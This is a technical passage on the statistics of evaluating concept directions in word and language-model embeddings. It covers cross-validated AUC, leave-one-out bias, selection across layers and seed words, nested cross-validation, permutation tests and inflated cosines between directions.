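For the outer tenths, k is 3.25. Preacher and colleagues cite a formula that Karl Pearson published in 1903 to correct for this kind of selection. Here it gives r = r′ / √(k − (k − 1)r′²), which converts 0.49 back to 0.30. Preacher and colleagues had not seen any recent study of extreme groups use such a correction.

When measuring each item is expensive, choosing items from the two extremes makes a correlation easier to detect with the same number of measurements. But Preacher and colleagues note that this advantage disappears if the researcher has already collected data over the whole range and then discards the middle, which is the usual situation with labelled sentences. They also cite a 1961 warning that such a design can show whether a linear relationship exists but not how strong it is. The correlation is also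 inflated if a researcher projects thousands of texts and asks people to rate only those with the most extreme projections.

Preacher and colleagues argue that most questionnaires are more reliable for people near the middle than for people at the extremes, because most of the questions distinguish best between people near the middle. This contradicts a common defence of dropping the middle, which is that middling labels are unreliable. In their example of a 15-question scale, reliability was 0.42 within the middle half of people and 0.35 within each outer quarter. Combining the two outer quarters raised it to 0.88, compared with 0.81 for everyone, but only because the people in the combined group differed more from one another.

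Ratings of sentences may behave differently, since an average of 3 out of 5 can come from readers who all chose 3 or from readers who split between 1 and 5. Both kinds of sentence will appear in new texts the direction is used on, so both belong in the test. Items with yes-or-no labels on which the raters disagreed belong there for the same reason. A researcher can report a separate score for the clear cases alongside the full score, but not in place of it.

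Dropping the middle items can also hide a direction's failure on them. Suppose nine sentences have sentiment ratings from 1 to 9. The direction places the three most negative sentences lowest, but it places the three neutral ones above the three most positive. Within each group, the order is correct. The Spearman correlation is 1 for the outer six sentences but 0.55 for all nine.

Bitterness did not work as a scale in the food-ingredient study. Radzikowski and Chen built a line from the ingredients graded least bitter to those graded most bitter and found a correlation of only 0.03 across all 1,032 ingredients. Comparing the two poles alone would still have shown a gap, because their centroids always lie apart on such a line. The held-out score for the yes-or-no labels showed that the embeddings contain some information about bitterness, but they do not contain a steady gradient.

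Middling items never help to define a direction between two poles, but they should still go into folds too. The researcher then scores each one once, on the direction computed from the training items for its fold. This gives every item equal weight and avoids scoring a middling sentence on a direction that its own paraphrase helped to define.

### Averaging or pooling

There are two common ways to combine the folds. Averaging computes a score within each fold and takes the mean. Pooling puts all the held-out projections into one list and computes a single score. For the six food words, the sweet word had a higher projection than the unsweet one in two of the three folds, so the average AUC is 0.67. Pooling the same six projections gives nine comparisons instead of three, eight of them correct, so the AUC is 0.89.

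Pooling makes more use of the data, but it compares projections onto different directions, and those projections may not share an origin or a scale. If the average embedding is far from zero, as it often is, a small rotation of the direction moves every projection in that fold up or down together. Suppose the average embedding has length 0.6 and its cosine with the direction is 0.05 in one fold and 0.15 in another. Projections in the second fold are then 0.06 higher for reasons unrelated to the concept. That is more than half the standard deviation of the invented sentences' projections, which is 0.1. The scale can differ too, because one fold's direction may lie closer than another's to a dimension along which the embeddings vary a lot.

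Forman and Scholz, in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, found that papers and software packages compute cross-validated AUC and F1 in incompatible ways and seldom give the details. So an AUC described only as "five-fold cross-validated" is ambiguous.

### Why pooled leave-one-out scores can be too low

Leave-one-out cross-validation holds out one item at a time. An AUC can't be computed from a single item, so the only option is to pool the scores from all folds and compute one AUC. Holding out an item also makes its label slightly rarer in the training set, which is the imbalance that stratified folds are meant to avoid. On data with no signal, this imbalance can push the AUC far below chance.

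A predictor that ignores the embeddings and outputs only the share of positives in its training set can still get a pooled AUC of 0 or 1. With 10 positive and 10 negative items, each held out in turn, it scores every positive 9/19, or 0.474, and every negative 10/19, or 0.526. Every positive scores below every negative, so the pooled AUC is 0. If the predictor outputs minus the share instead, the AUC is 1.

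*Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2024) measured the effect on ordinary classifiers, whose outputs stay close to the share of positives in the training set when the features barely predict the label. On random data, where a fair test would give an average AUC of 0.5, logistic regression had an average leave-one-out AUC of 0.23. With a heavy penalty on large weights, the AUC was 0. Random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers were much less affected, with an AUC of 0.48.

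Larger folds reduce the bias but don't always remove it. In Austin and colleagues' simulations, the predictor that outputs minus the share still had an average AUC of 0.55 with 100 items per fold. *Stratification bias in low signal microarray studies* (Parker, Günter and Bedo, 2007) had already reported pooled AUCs below 0.3 on random data with ten folds. AUC is insensitive to class proportions only for a single classifier, and pooling mixes the outputs of classifiers trained on different proportions.

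Plain projections onto a difference of means have no such constant built in, so they mostly escape. If we leave out one item at a time and don't scale the directions to unit length, the gap between the average positive and the average negative projection is exactly

‖v‖² − T₊/n₁ − T₋/n₀

where T₊ and T₋ are the estimates of tr Σ from each group. This is the noise-corrected estimate of ‖δ‖² from earlier, which was 18.7 for the six words, and it averages zero when the labels are meaningless. A mild form of the bias returns if the researcher subtracts the midpoint between the training centroids from each projection. The centroid that has lost an item is slightly noisier and so tends to lie slightly further out, which moves the midpoint towards the held-out item's own side. With 20 invented sentences per group, this would lower the gap by about 8%.

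Pooling a classifier's outputs requires a stronger remedy. Parker and colleagues recommend computing the AUC within each fold and averaging the results, which avoids the bias because it never compares outputs from different classifiers. Stratifying the folds also works, but only if every fold has exactly the same proportion of positives. Austin and colleagues held out five items at a time from random data. When 20% of the items were positive, each fold could have exactly one positive, and the average AUC was 0.50. When 10% or 50% were positive, an exact split was impossible and the AUC was below 0.45.

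Their own solution is to drop one random training item with the opposite label to the held-out one. In the example above, every training set then has nine positives and nine negatives. On 49 public data sets, each cut down to 50 items, this raised the median AUC of logistic regression from 0.74 to 0.81. Several of these data sets had an AUC of 0 under ordinary leave-one-out, but none fell below 0.4 after rebalancing. In four reanalyses of published medical models, the gains were at most about 0.02, because those models already had a fairly strong signal.

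The bias can also lead to choosing a worse model. The predictions of heavily penalised classifiers stay closest to the class share in the training set, so pooled leave-one-out makes these classifiers look worse than they are and favours a weaker penalty. In data on side effects of cancer treatment, Austin and colleagues found that the best penalty under rebalanced cross-validation was several orders of magnitude stronger than the best one under ordinary leave-one-out.

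Austin and colleagues advise against adjusting each output by the average output on the training items before pooling. The adjustments they tried worked for logistic regression but made some nearest-neighbour classifiers look better than they were, because the held-out label can be inferred from the training average.

For small data sets, leave-pair-out cross-validation combines the advantages of averaging and pooling. It holds out one positive and one negative item, builds a direction from the rest, and checks whether the positive item scores higher. The AUC is the share of all such pairs that are ordered correctly. The six food words need nine directions, one per pair, and eight pairs are ordered correctly, so the AUC is again 0.89. Montoya Perez, Airola and colleagues (2018), in *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis*, describe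 the resulting AUC as almost unbiased. They extend the method to pairs with the same label and rank each item by how many comparisons it wins, which also lets researchers examine different cut-offs. With 20 items per group, leave-pair-out needs 400 directions, which take almost no time to compute as differences of means. Any items related to the held-out pair still have to be left out of the training set.

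### How noisy small folds are

Averaging within folds has its own difficulty when the folds are small. If two rankings of n items are unrelated, their Spearman correlation has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of

1/√(n − 1)

| Items in the fold | Standard deviation for unrelated rankings | Approximate loss when the true correlation is weak |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.45 | 14% |
| 10 | 0.33 | 9% |
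| 20 | 0.23 | 5% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 1% |

With six items, about one random ranking in eight scores 0.6 or more, so a single fold of this size provides almost no evidence. A later section checks chilli-heat scores that come from folds of about this size.

The last column shows a bias that averaging doesn't remove. Small samples pull Spearman's correlation towards zero. Write ρ for its value in the whole population and τ for Kendall's tau, which is the chance that a random pair of items is in the right order minus the chance that it is in the wrong order. The average score in samples of n items is

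((n − 2)ρ + 3τ) / (n + 1)

With two items, the ranks show only which item is higher, so the average is τ. As n grows, the average approaches ρ. For bell-shaped data with ρ = 0.50, τ is about 0.35, and folds of six average 0.43. With six items, the average is about an eighth below ρ for most correlations a researcher is likely to see.

AUC has no such bias, because it is the share of pairs ordered correctly. Cohen's d is biased in the other direction, averaging about 15% too large with four positives and four negatives in a fold, because the measured spread within such small groups tends to be too low.

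These errors are a reason to use fewer, larger folds when items are scarce, even though each direction then has fewer training items. With 60 items, five folds of 12 shrink a weak correlation by about 8%, compared with 14% for ten folds of six. To find how much of the shrinkage comes from fold size, the researcher can take the direction built from all the items, score it on each fold separately, and average the results. This in-sample score has the same small-sample bias as the held-out score, so the bias cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

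### Repeating the split

Repeating the whole procedure with new random folds, say 20 times, and averaging the results removes most of the variation caused by the random split. It also includes many of the positive–negative pairs that a single run misses because they fall in different folds. With 20 positives and 20 negatives in five balanced folds, one run compares only 80 of the 400 pairs. After 20 runs, about 99% of the pairs have shared a fold at least once.

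The luck of the sample remains, since all 20 runs use the same 40 sentences. In symbols, the variance of the final score is roughly

sample variance + split variance / number of runs

and more runs shrink only the second term. For an AUC of 0.68 with 20 items per group, a standard formula puts the uncertainty from the choice of test items alone at about 0.085. Only more labelled items can reduce it.

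Treating the AUCs of individual folds as independent makes the reported uncertainty far too small. In the example, these AUCs would have a standard deviation of about 0.20, and twenty runs of five folds give 100 of them. Dividing 0.20 by √100 gives a standard error of 0.02 and a 95% interval of 0.64 to 0.72. This calculation assumes 800 separate test sentences, but every run reuses the same 40.

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, measured how often tests that ignore the dependence between folds report a false difference between two models. They simulated 420 scenarios in which both models were equally good, so a valid test would report a difference at most 5% of the time. Ordinary paired tests reported one about 19% of the time after a single run of ten-fold cross-validation and 77% of the time after 30 runs. The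 rate approaches 100% with more runs, because any tiny chance difference in the sample becomes statistically significant once the apparent number of observations is large enough. Of 210 biomedical studies in leading journals whose tests they could assess, 97% had used tests that ignore this dependence. Zeng and colleagues stress that these studies' findings are not necessarily false, since a large difference may survive a valid test.

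One run of cross-validation can't reveal how dependent its folds are. The variance observed among the fold scores is, on average, the true variance multiplied by one minus their correlation, and many combinations of the two give the same product. A widely used correction by Nadeau and Bengio assumes that the correlation equals the share of items in each test fold. The standard error is then

s √(1/J + n_test/n_train)

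where s is the standard deviation of the J fold scores, and n_test and n_train are the numbers of test and training items. For the 100 AUCs this is 0.20 × √(0.01 + 0.25), or about 0.10, five times the naive value. The 95% interval becomes 0.48 to 0.88. With only 40 sentences, an AUC of 0.68 is thus compatible with no signal at all.

The assumption behind the correction is only approximate. In Zeng and colleagues' main simulations, the correction produced clearly too many false positives in 19% of scenarios with five folds and in 44% with ten. They propose an alternative called SHARP, which repeatedly divides the items into random halves and cross-validates within each half. The two halves share no items, so their scores are independent, and the differences between them give an estimate of the sampling variance. SHARP kept false positives close to the intended rate in nearly all scenarios.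 However, it builds each direction from less than half of the items, which is a serious drawback for difference-of-means directions when there are only a few dozen items. Zeng and colleagues consider the older correction reasonable when data are scarce, and five folds look safer for it than ten.

### What to report

Researchers should report the in-sample score, the held-out score and the shrinkage between them, along with the number of items (and of groups, if some items are related) and the size of the folds. They should also state whether the held-out score is an average over folds or comes from pooled projections, how many times they repeated the split, and how they calculated any interval. An unexplained "± 0.20" could be the spread between folds, the spread between runs or a standard error, and these differ widely.

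For the invented sentences, such a report might read: "The AUC was 0.98 in-sample and 0.68 held-out, a shrinkage of 0.30. The corrected 95% interval for the held-out AUC was 0.48 to 0.88. We scored all 40 sentences, which are unrelated to one another, in five folds of four positive and four negative sentences each, and averaged the AUC over the folds and over 20 random splits."

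## Choosing layers and seed words, and testing against shuffled labels

In discussing held-out scores, we have so far assumed that the researcher chose one way of building the direction before seeing any results. Researchers usually have many candidates, and reporting the one with the best held-out score introduces selection bias.

### How high the best of many can go

Suppose a direction has nothing to do with truth, and a researcher uses it to rank 45 true and 45 false statements. Its AUC is 0.5 on average, but it varies by chance with a standard deviation of

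√((n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 n₁n₀)) = √(91 / 24,300) ≈ 0.061

A model with 28 layers gives 29 candidate directions if we include its input embeddings. The largest of 29 independent draws from a bell curve lies on average 2.03 standard deviations above the mean. If the 29 results were independent, the best AUC would therefore average 0.5 + 2.03 × 0.061, or about 0.62.

| Meaningless options tried | Average best AUC, 20 items per group | 45 per group | 400 per group |
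|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| 29 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 700 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.56 |

Seven hundred options may sound like a lot, but choices multiply. Analysts commonly choose among:

- layers of a model
- embedding models
- pooling rules, such as averaging the vectors of all the words in a text or taking only the last one
- lists of seed words
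- label schemes, such as grades or yes-or-no labels (the food-ingredient study changed schemes for sour and bitter, as a later section describes)
- concepts to report

Combining 29 layers, three pooling rules, two label schemes and four seed lists already gives 696 combinations to choose from. Choosing which concepts to report also introduces selection bias. If a researcher tests 20 meaningless concepts on 45 items per group and reports the best three, their average AUC will be about 0.59.

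Real options are rarely independent, because neighbouring layers represent a text in similar ways. If the chance errors of any two options have a correlation of ρ, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.5, the best of 29 meaningless layers scores 0.59 on average instead of 0.62. The inflation is also small when one option is much better than the others, because it would score highest without any luck.

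### How much seed words matter

When a direction is built from seed words, the items it ranks don't contribute to it, but the choice of seed words can change the result considerably. In *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020) built a separate direction from each of the ten gender pairs in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*. They then projected 320 professions onto all ten directions, using embeddings trained on news text.

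Only about a quarter of the professions fell on the same side of zero for every word pair. "Surgeon" scored as male on the she–he direction but female on the woman–man direction. Switching from one pair to another changed a profession's score by more than one standard deviation in 66% of cases. On a closely related measure, even gal–guy and its capitalized form, Gal–Guy, gave professions the same male or female label hardly more often than chance.

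These figures partly overstate the problem for anyone who uses a direction to rank words. If a new seed pair moves every profession towards the male end by the same amount, many professions switch from the female side to the male side, but their order stays the same. A direction built from a single pair is also noisier than one built from several.

Longer lists don't remove the problem. Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, collected 178 seed sets from 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias. As an example, they tested whether reviews of romance novels portray women more negatively than reviews of history and biography books do. They measured how close several published lists of female words lay to a set of unpleasant words in embeddings of each kind of review. One list began "woman, girl, she, mother, gal" and another "lady, nun, heroine, actress, businesswoman". Some lists showed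 no clear difference between the genres, while others showed a large one.

Some seed lists also contain words that already carry the association the researcher is testing for. Antoniak and Mimno found a list for domestic work that included "mom", which guarantees some association with women, and a list for ugliness that included "fat" and "wrinkled".

How the words are paired can matter too. When Antoniak and Mimno shuffled the pairings of male and female words, the leading direction of the pair differences no longer stood out from the other directions. For social class, the leading direction explained more of the variation with shuffled pairs than with the intended ones, such as richest–poorest. A difference of means avoids this problem because it is the same for every pairing.

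Guilbeault and Desikan report how much the choice of seed words affects one of their results. They tested whether masculine words are more abstract in Dutch, using five seed pairs chosen before they looked at any results, and later tried others. A negative correlation means that more masculine words are more abstract.

| Dutch seed pairs | Correlation with concreteness, 23,758 words |
|---|---|
| Five pairs chosen in advance | −0.268 |
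| The same five, leaving out one at a time | −0.148 to −0.339 |
| Ten pairs | −0.292 |
| *heer–dame* (gentleman–lady) alone | −0.375 |
| *man–vrouw* (man–woman) alone | +0.239 |
| Pronoun pairs | +0.217 |

The pronouns fail because *zij* means both "she" and "they", and *haar* means both "her" and "hair". The failure of *man–vrouw* is harder to foresee. *Man* is also used informally to address someone, so the male end of that direction was full of slang for foolish or idle men, while the female end held abstract nouns such as the word for motherhood.

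The 95% interval for the main result runs from −0.279 to −0.256, but it reflects only the choice of words to rank. If we treat the five seed pairs as a random sample of possible pairs, the leave-one-out results imply a standard error of about 0.13, roughly twenty times the one behind that interval. This estimate is imprecise because there are only five pairs, and researchers don't usually pick seed pairs at random, but the choice of seeds is clearly the larger source of uncertainty.

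Researchers can test a seed list without using the outcome. Guilbeault and Desikan checked that their direction placed the male word above the female one in all 27 gendered pairs not used as seeds, and they inspected the words at both ends. A list chosen this way can still be poor, but it was not selected for producing the desired correlation.

### Nested cross-validation

In nested cross-validation, a second, inner round makes the choice, using training items only. For 29 layers, the steps are:

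1. Divide the items into five outer folds, keeping related items together, and set one fold aside.
2. Divide the remaining items into five inner folds, again keeping related items together.
3. For each layer, run ordinary cross-validation on the inner folds and record the average score.
4. Pick the layer with the highest inner score.
5. Build a direction at that layer from all the items outside the outer fold, and score the items in the outer fold on it.
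6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for the other outer folds, and average the five outer scores.

If the embeddings contain no information about the concept, the highest inner score will be well above 0.5, but the outer score will average 0.5. The layer chosen in step 4 can differ between outer folds, so the outer score is not the score of any particular layer. To get a direction for later use, the researcher runs steps 2 to 4 again on all the items and builds the direction at the chosen layer.

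In the best-known demonstration, from medical statistics, Varma and Simon generated data in which two classes did not differ (*Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, 2006). They tuned two kinds of classifier to minimise the cross-validated error, then measured the true error on independent data. According to the summary in *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* (2019), the ordinary cross-validated error was considerably too optimistic, while the nested estimate was almost unbiased. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* (2014) notes that the statistician Stone had already described the same procedure as "cross-validatory assessment of the cross-validatory choice".

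Varma and Simon used only one sample size. The 2019 paper varied it, again with pure noise, and found that accuracy stayed at chance for every size with both nested cross-validation and a simple split into training and test sets. Scores were too high only when the validation had mixed training and test data. This contradicts earlier researchers, who had attributed above-chance accuracies in small samples to the samples being a poor approximation of randomness.

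The procedure above takes very little computation when directions are differences of means. It needs 5 × (29 × 5 + 1) = 730 directions, each of which takes a few additions and one subtraction, and the model has to process each text only once. Nesting the choice among whole classification methods, each with its own tuning, is much more demanding. *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation* (2009) warns that this would take an extreme amount of computation, though it also recommends against reporting only the best of 124 error estimates.

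A more serious limitation is that the inner round bases each choice on few items, only 36 pairs of statements when there are 45 in total. Suppose that two layers have true AUCs of 0.70 and 0.75 and that their chance errors correlate at 0.5. The inner round then picks the better layer only about four times in five. The nested score includes these wrong choices, so it is somewhat lower than the best layer's score.

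The score also depends on the random split. *Estimating misclassification error* (2012) recommends repeating ordinary cross-validation 10 to 30 times when there are few items and many dimensions. Repetition is at least as necessary for nested cross-validation.

### A nested check that covers only part of the choice

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, used nested cross-validation to check their results. They trained classifiers on the activations of 11 language models to distinguish correct from incorrect answers to 817 questions. They first reduced the activations to the few dimensions that vary most closely with the labels.

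| Model | Nested AUC | Ordinary AUC with eight dimensions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 0.905 | 0.910 | +0.005 |
| GPT-2-Large | 0.788 | 0.761 | −0.026 |

Cho and colleagues conclude that choosing these settings did not inflate their scores. But their comparison of ordinary and nested scores doesn't quite test this, because the ordinary score uses a fixed number of dimensions instead of the best one. With five dimensions, the ordinary AUC for Qwen2-7B was 0.916, 0.011 above the nested score.

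The inner round also compared only numbers of dimensions, although the main text mentions layers too. Cho and colleagues had already picked each model's layer by its held-out AUC, and the check doesn't cover that choice. The resulting bias is probably small. With 817 questions, an AUC near 0.91 has a standard error of less than 0.01, so even the highest AUC among 32 equally good, independent layers would be only about 0.015 too high.

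Their outer folds keep both answers to a question together, but the inner folds balance only the labels, so a question's correct answer can be in an inner training set while its incorrect answer is in the inner test set. As in the earlier example of split pairs, this can distort the inner scores. The distortion can lead to a worse choice, but it can't inflate the outer score.

### Choosing on one data set and confirming on another

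It is often simpler to make and fix every choice on one data set, then score a second data set once. Guilbeault and Desikan did this with their seed words, translating the five Dutch pairs into Estonian, a language without grammatical gender. They found a correlation of −0.124 across 33,031 words, which is weaker than the Dutch result but has the same sign. No one had picked the pairs for how well they worked in Estonian.

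One data set is enough for both selection and testing if it is large. To find out which components of a language model's output layer matter for a task, He and colleagues split the task's items into two random halves. They picked the eight most important components using the first half and measured their effect on the second.

Choices can also carry over from one model to another, though a good layer in one model may be a poor one in the next. In Cho and colleagues' results, the best layer was 46–75% of the way through the eight larger models but was the last layer in all three GPT-2 models. The best layer can also change with new items, as a later section discusses. A poorly chosen layer makes the score too low, which is usually less misleading than a score that is too high. When no second data set or model is available, the researcher can report the scores of all the layers instead of only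 the best.

Selection bias needs no correction when it works against the researcher's claim. He et al. wanted to show that a partly trained model's internal state contains information that its output layer does not yet express. They decoded that state with output layers from many other stages of training and took the best result, which they treat as an upper bound. Early in training, a classifier trained directly on the internal state still did better. Picking the best result could only have raised the output layers' score, so selection bias can't explain the classifier's advantage.

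### Shuffling the labels

A permutation null shows how high a score the same procedure would reach if the labels meant nothing. The researcher shuffles the labels, reruns the whole procedure, records the score, and repeats this a few hundred times. With B shuffles,

p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

The smallest possible p is 1/(B + 1), so 200 shuffles cannot give a value below about 0.005.

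"The whole procedure" includes every choice that the real labels influenced. If the researcher picked the best of 29 layers, each shuffled run must also pick its own best layer. If the researcher instead shuffles the labels only at the winning layer, with 45 items per group, 5% of the shuffled AUCs will exceed 0.60. But if all 29 layers were independent and had no signal, the best one would exceed 0.60 about 77% of the time, so a meaningless result would usually look significant.

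A permutation test also does not account for options that were never part of the procedure. Antoniak and Mimno point out that shuffling the words within a chosen seed list cannot show what a different list would have given.

The shuffling must also preserve how the items are grouped. If each pair has one true and one false statement, the researcher should swap labels within pairs. If ten authors each wrote 20 poems and all of an author's poems have the same label, the researcher should shuffle the labels between authors, keeping one label for all of each author's poems. Shuffling the 200 poems individually would treat them as 200 independent observations and make the null scores vary too little.

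### The truth-direction study

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) applied a permutation null to a choice among layers. It used 45 pairs of statements, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", about facts that the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B can reproduce. At each of 29 layers, it computed the leading direction of the differences between true and false statements, keeping both statements of a pair in the same fold. The best held-out AUC was 0.938, at layer 16.

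Vicidomini then swapped "true" and "false" at random within the pairs, scanned all the layers again and kept the highest AUC. Over 200 such runs, the average was 0.588 and the 95th percentile was 0.664. None of the runs reached 0.938, so p is 1/201, or about 0.005.

The average of 0.588 is below the 0.62 expected for 29 independent layers. If we ignore the pairing of the statements, a correlation of 0.5 between the layers' chance errors would give about this average and a 95th percentile of about 0.67, which is also close to the observed value.

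Swapping labels within pairs does not change these directions, because a swap only reverses the sign of a pair's difference and the leading direction doesn't depend on those signs. The shuffled runs therefore use the same 29 lines in each fold as the real run. They differ only in which end of each line and which test statements count as true. With a difference of means, each shuffle would produce a new direction.

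The test is still valid because the labels had no other influence on the result. It checks whether true statements consistently fall on the same side of their false partners. Shuffling cannot rule out that they do so for a reason other than truth, for example because the words that make the statements true are more common.

Vicidomini is less clear about how the layer was chosen. The methods section describes the layer as "chosen on training folds", but then defines the test score as the maximum held-out AUC over all layers. A later table of 14 models also defines the best layer by its held-out AUC. The 0.938 therefore appears to be the best of 29 held-out scores. Choosing the layer this way doesn't affect the p-value, because the shuffled runs also used the best held-out score over all layers.

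However, 0.938 is probably a slightly high estimate of how well the direction works on new statements. An AUC this high has a standard error of only about 0.027 with 45 statements per group. If five layers were equally good and their errors had a correlation of 0.5, choosing the highest-scoring one would inflate the AUC by about 0.02. The average shuffled score exceeds 0.5 by 0.088, but subtracting that amount would correct too much, because AUCs vary more near 0.5 and because meaningless layers all have an equal chance of scoring highest.

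### Significance without a held-out score

Wei and colleagues, whose simulation with 1,000 dimensions appeared earlier, use shuffled labels to test an in-sample score. They call the test DiProPerm, after its three steps:

1. Direction: find a direction that separates the two groups, using all the items.
2. Projection: project the same items onto it and measure the gap between the groups.
3. Permutation: shuffle the labels and repeat both steps, including finding a new direction, many times.

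The real gap and the shuffled gaps are all inflated, so comparing them is fair. The test needs no split, so it is convenient for small data sets, but it does need a suitable score. When a classifier has more dimensions than items, its in-sample AUC is usually 1 for the real labels and for every shuffle, so only the size of the gap can distinguish them.

A significant result shows that the groups differ, but not by how much. Here are the invented sentences again, where the true direction has a d of 1.4:

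| | 20 sentences per group | 400 sentences per group |
|---|---|---|
| In-sample d, real labels | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| Typical in-sample d, shuffled labels | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Share of shuffles that reach the real gap | about 1 in 20 | practically none |
| Held-out d | 0.7 | 1.3 |

The concept is equally strong in both columns. The larger sample gives far stronger evidence that a difference exists, even though its in-sample d is lower. With 20 sentences per group, the in-sample AUC of 0.98 is only slightly above the 0.96 that shuffled labels typically reach.

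A p-value from held-out scores doesn't measure strength either. Vicidomini repeated the analysis on 250 pairs from CounterFact, a data set with many more obscure facts, and on a mixture of two data sets. The AUCs were 0.792 and 0.638, compared with 0.938 for the familiar facts, but p was 0.005 in all three cases because no shuffled run reached the real score. Researchers need the held-out score itself to describe how well a direction works.

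### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed control tasks to measure how much of a classifier's score comes from memorising particular words. In a control task, the researcher gives each word a random label and keeps that label wherever the word occurs, in both the training and test sets. The embeddings can't encode random labels as a concept, so a classifier can succeed only by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang define "selectivity" as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

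The same check works for concept directions. For example, a direction for animal words might have an AUC of 0.85 on a random split, while a direction fitted to random labels, with "dog", "Dog" and "dogs" sharing a label, reaches 0.65. The control scores well above chance because forms of the same word appear in both the training and test sets, so the split needs to keep all forms of a word in the same set. The control should then score about 0.5.

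Researchers now use the term for several other checks. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers to detect ambition, investigation, democracy and envy in the activations of language models. As controls, they randomised either the training labels or the texts behind the training embeddings, then scored the classifier on the original test set. They take a sharp drop in accuracy as evidence that the classifier relies on a real link between embeddings and labels.

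This is a weaker check than Hewitt and Liang's. A classifier trained on random labels should be right about half the time on real test labels, even if it has memorised every training example. Almost any classifier would therefore show the drop, and a failure to show it would mainly suggest an error in the code or the data.

Abdelwahab and colleagues also limit how much a classifier can memorise by reducing the number of embedding dimensions. Their ambition data set has about 8,300 training examples, and Llama-3-8B's embeddings have 4,096 dimensions. By Cover's formula, a linear classifier using all 4,096 could perfectly fit about one in eight random labellings of the examples. With 80 dimensions it could fit practically none, and Abdelwahab and colleagues report good accuracy with fewer than 80.

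He and colleagues use a wider set of controls, each aimed at a different explanation for a high score:

| Control | What a high score would mean |
|---|---|
| Random numbers in place of the model's internal states | The classifier can fit unrelated inputs |
| Only the words of the prompt | Surface features are enough |
| The model before any training | The information does not come from what the model learned |
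| Shuffled labels | The procedure itself inflates the score |

Their classifiers for shuffled labels stayed below 0.56 (chance is 0.5). For categories of vocabulary entries, such as nouns for animals, they also shuffled labels only among entries with similar frequency, length and other surface properties. The scores on these shuffled labels therefore include whatever those properties alone can predict. If the score on the real labels is clearly higher, the classifier must be using something besides those properties. Ordinary shuffling cannot show this.

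Item design can also provide a control. Vicidomini ends every statement with a full stop and reads the model's activations there. At layer 0, before the model has processed any context, the full stop has the same embedding in every statement, so the AUC must be exactly 0.5. Without the full stop, the last word makes the statement true or false, and the average AUC at layer 0 across six models was 0.534. The difference is small, but at later layers the direction would also partly reflect which words came last.

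## Comparing two directions with each other

Researchers also compare concept directions with one another, usually by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. If the directions for "polite" and "formal" lie close together, the model seems to represent the two concepts in similar ways. The angles between taste directions are checked in a later section.

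Two directions built from the same items contain the same sampling noise, which can make them look alike even when the concepts have nothing in common. Holding out items therefore still matters, even though the comparison doesn't score any.

### How labels alone produce a high cosine

Suppose we label 40 sentences as polite or not and as formal or not, with 20 positives for each concept. The embeddings contain no information about either concept. Each difference of means is then a weighted sum of the sentences' random deviations εᵢ, with a weight of +2/n for a positive sentence and −2/n for a negative one, where n = 40.

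The dot product of the two arrows multiplies each sentence's deviation by itself. This contributes +4‖εᵢ‖²/n² if the sentence's two labels agree and −4‖εᵢ‖²/n² if they differ. Products of different sentences' deviations average out to zero, as before. On average, therefore,

v_A · v_B ≈ (4/n) × tr Σ × (share of labels that agree − share that differ)

Each arrow has an expected squared length of (4/n) × tr Σ. Dividing by it leaves

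cosine ≈ share that agree − share that differ

For balanced labels, this difference equals the correlation between the two sets of labels. If 32 of the 40 sentences have the same label for both concepts, the correlation is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the cosine will be near 0.6 even if the embeddings contain no signal. With an effective dimension of 50, it would typically fall between 0.5 and 0.7. The cosine is also near the label correlation for unbalanced labels, because the weights are still a shifted and rescaled copy of the labels.

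If there is no signal, adding sentences doesn't change the expected cosine. Both vectors get shorter at the same rate, so it is 0.6 with 40 sentences and with 40,000.

When the embeddings do contain the concepts, the cosine is a weighted average of the true cosine and the label correlation. If both directions have the same inflation factor F,

cosine ≈ (1/F) × true cosine + (1 − 1/F) × label correlation

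where the true cosine is the one between the two population differences δ. Negatively correlated labels, such as "sweet" and "savoury", make two faint concepts look like opposites.

### Using different items for each direction

The remedy is to build one direction from a random half of the items and the other from the remaining half, keeping related items in the same half. The two vectors then have independent noise, and their dot product is correct on average. But the noise still lengthens both vectors, so dividing by their lengths pulls the cosine towards zero. The table shows the results of this method for the invented sentences from earlier, with a label correlation of 0.6.

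| True cosine | Same items, 20 per group | Split halves, 20 per group | Same items, 400 per group | Split halves, 400 per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.95 | 0.77 |

With 20 sentences per group, two estimates of the same direction have a split-half cosine of only 0.14. A researcher who ignored the noise would wrongly conclude that the concepts are unrelated.

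To correct for this, build both directions in both halves, without scaling them to unit length. Write A₁ and A₂ for the two versions of the first direction and B₁ and B₂ for those of the second. Then

true cosine ≈ ½(A₁ · B₂ + A₂ · B₁) / √((A₁ · A₂)(B₁ · B₂))

None of these products multiplies an item by itself. Psychologists correct the correlation between two unreliable tests in much the same way. Averaging each product over many random splits before dividing works best.

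The correction can fail when there is too little data. With 20 invented sentences per group and noise spread equally over 60 dimensions, A₁ · A₂ averages 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.018. It is negative about one time in eight, and then the formula gives no sensible answer because the data are too weak to measure the angle.

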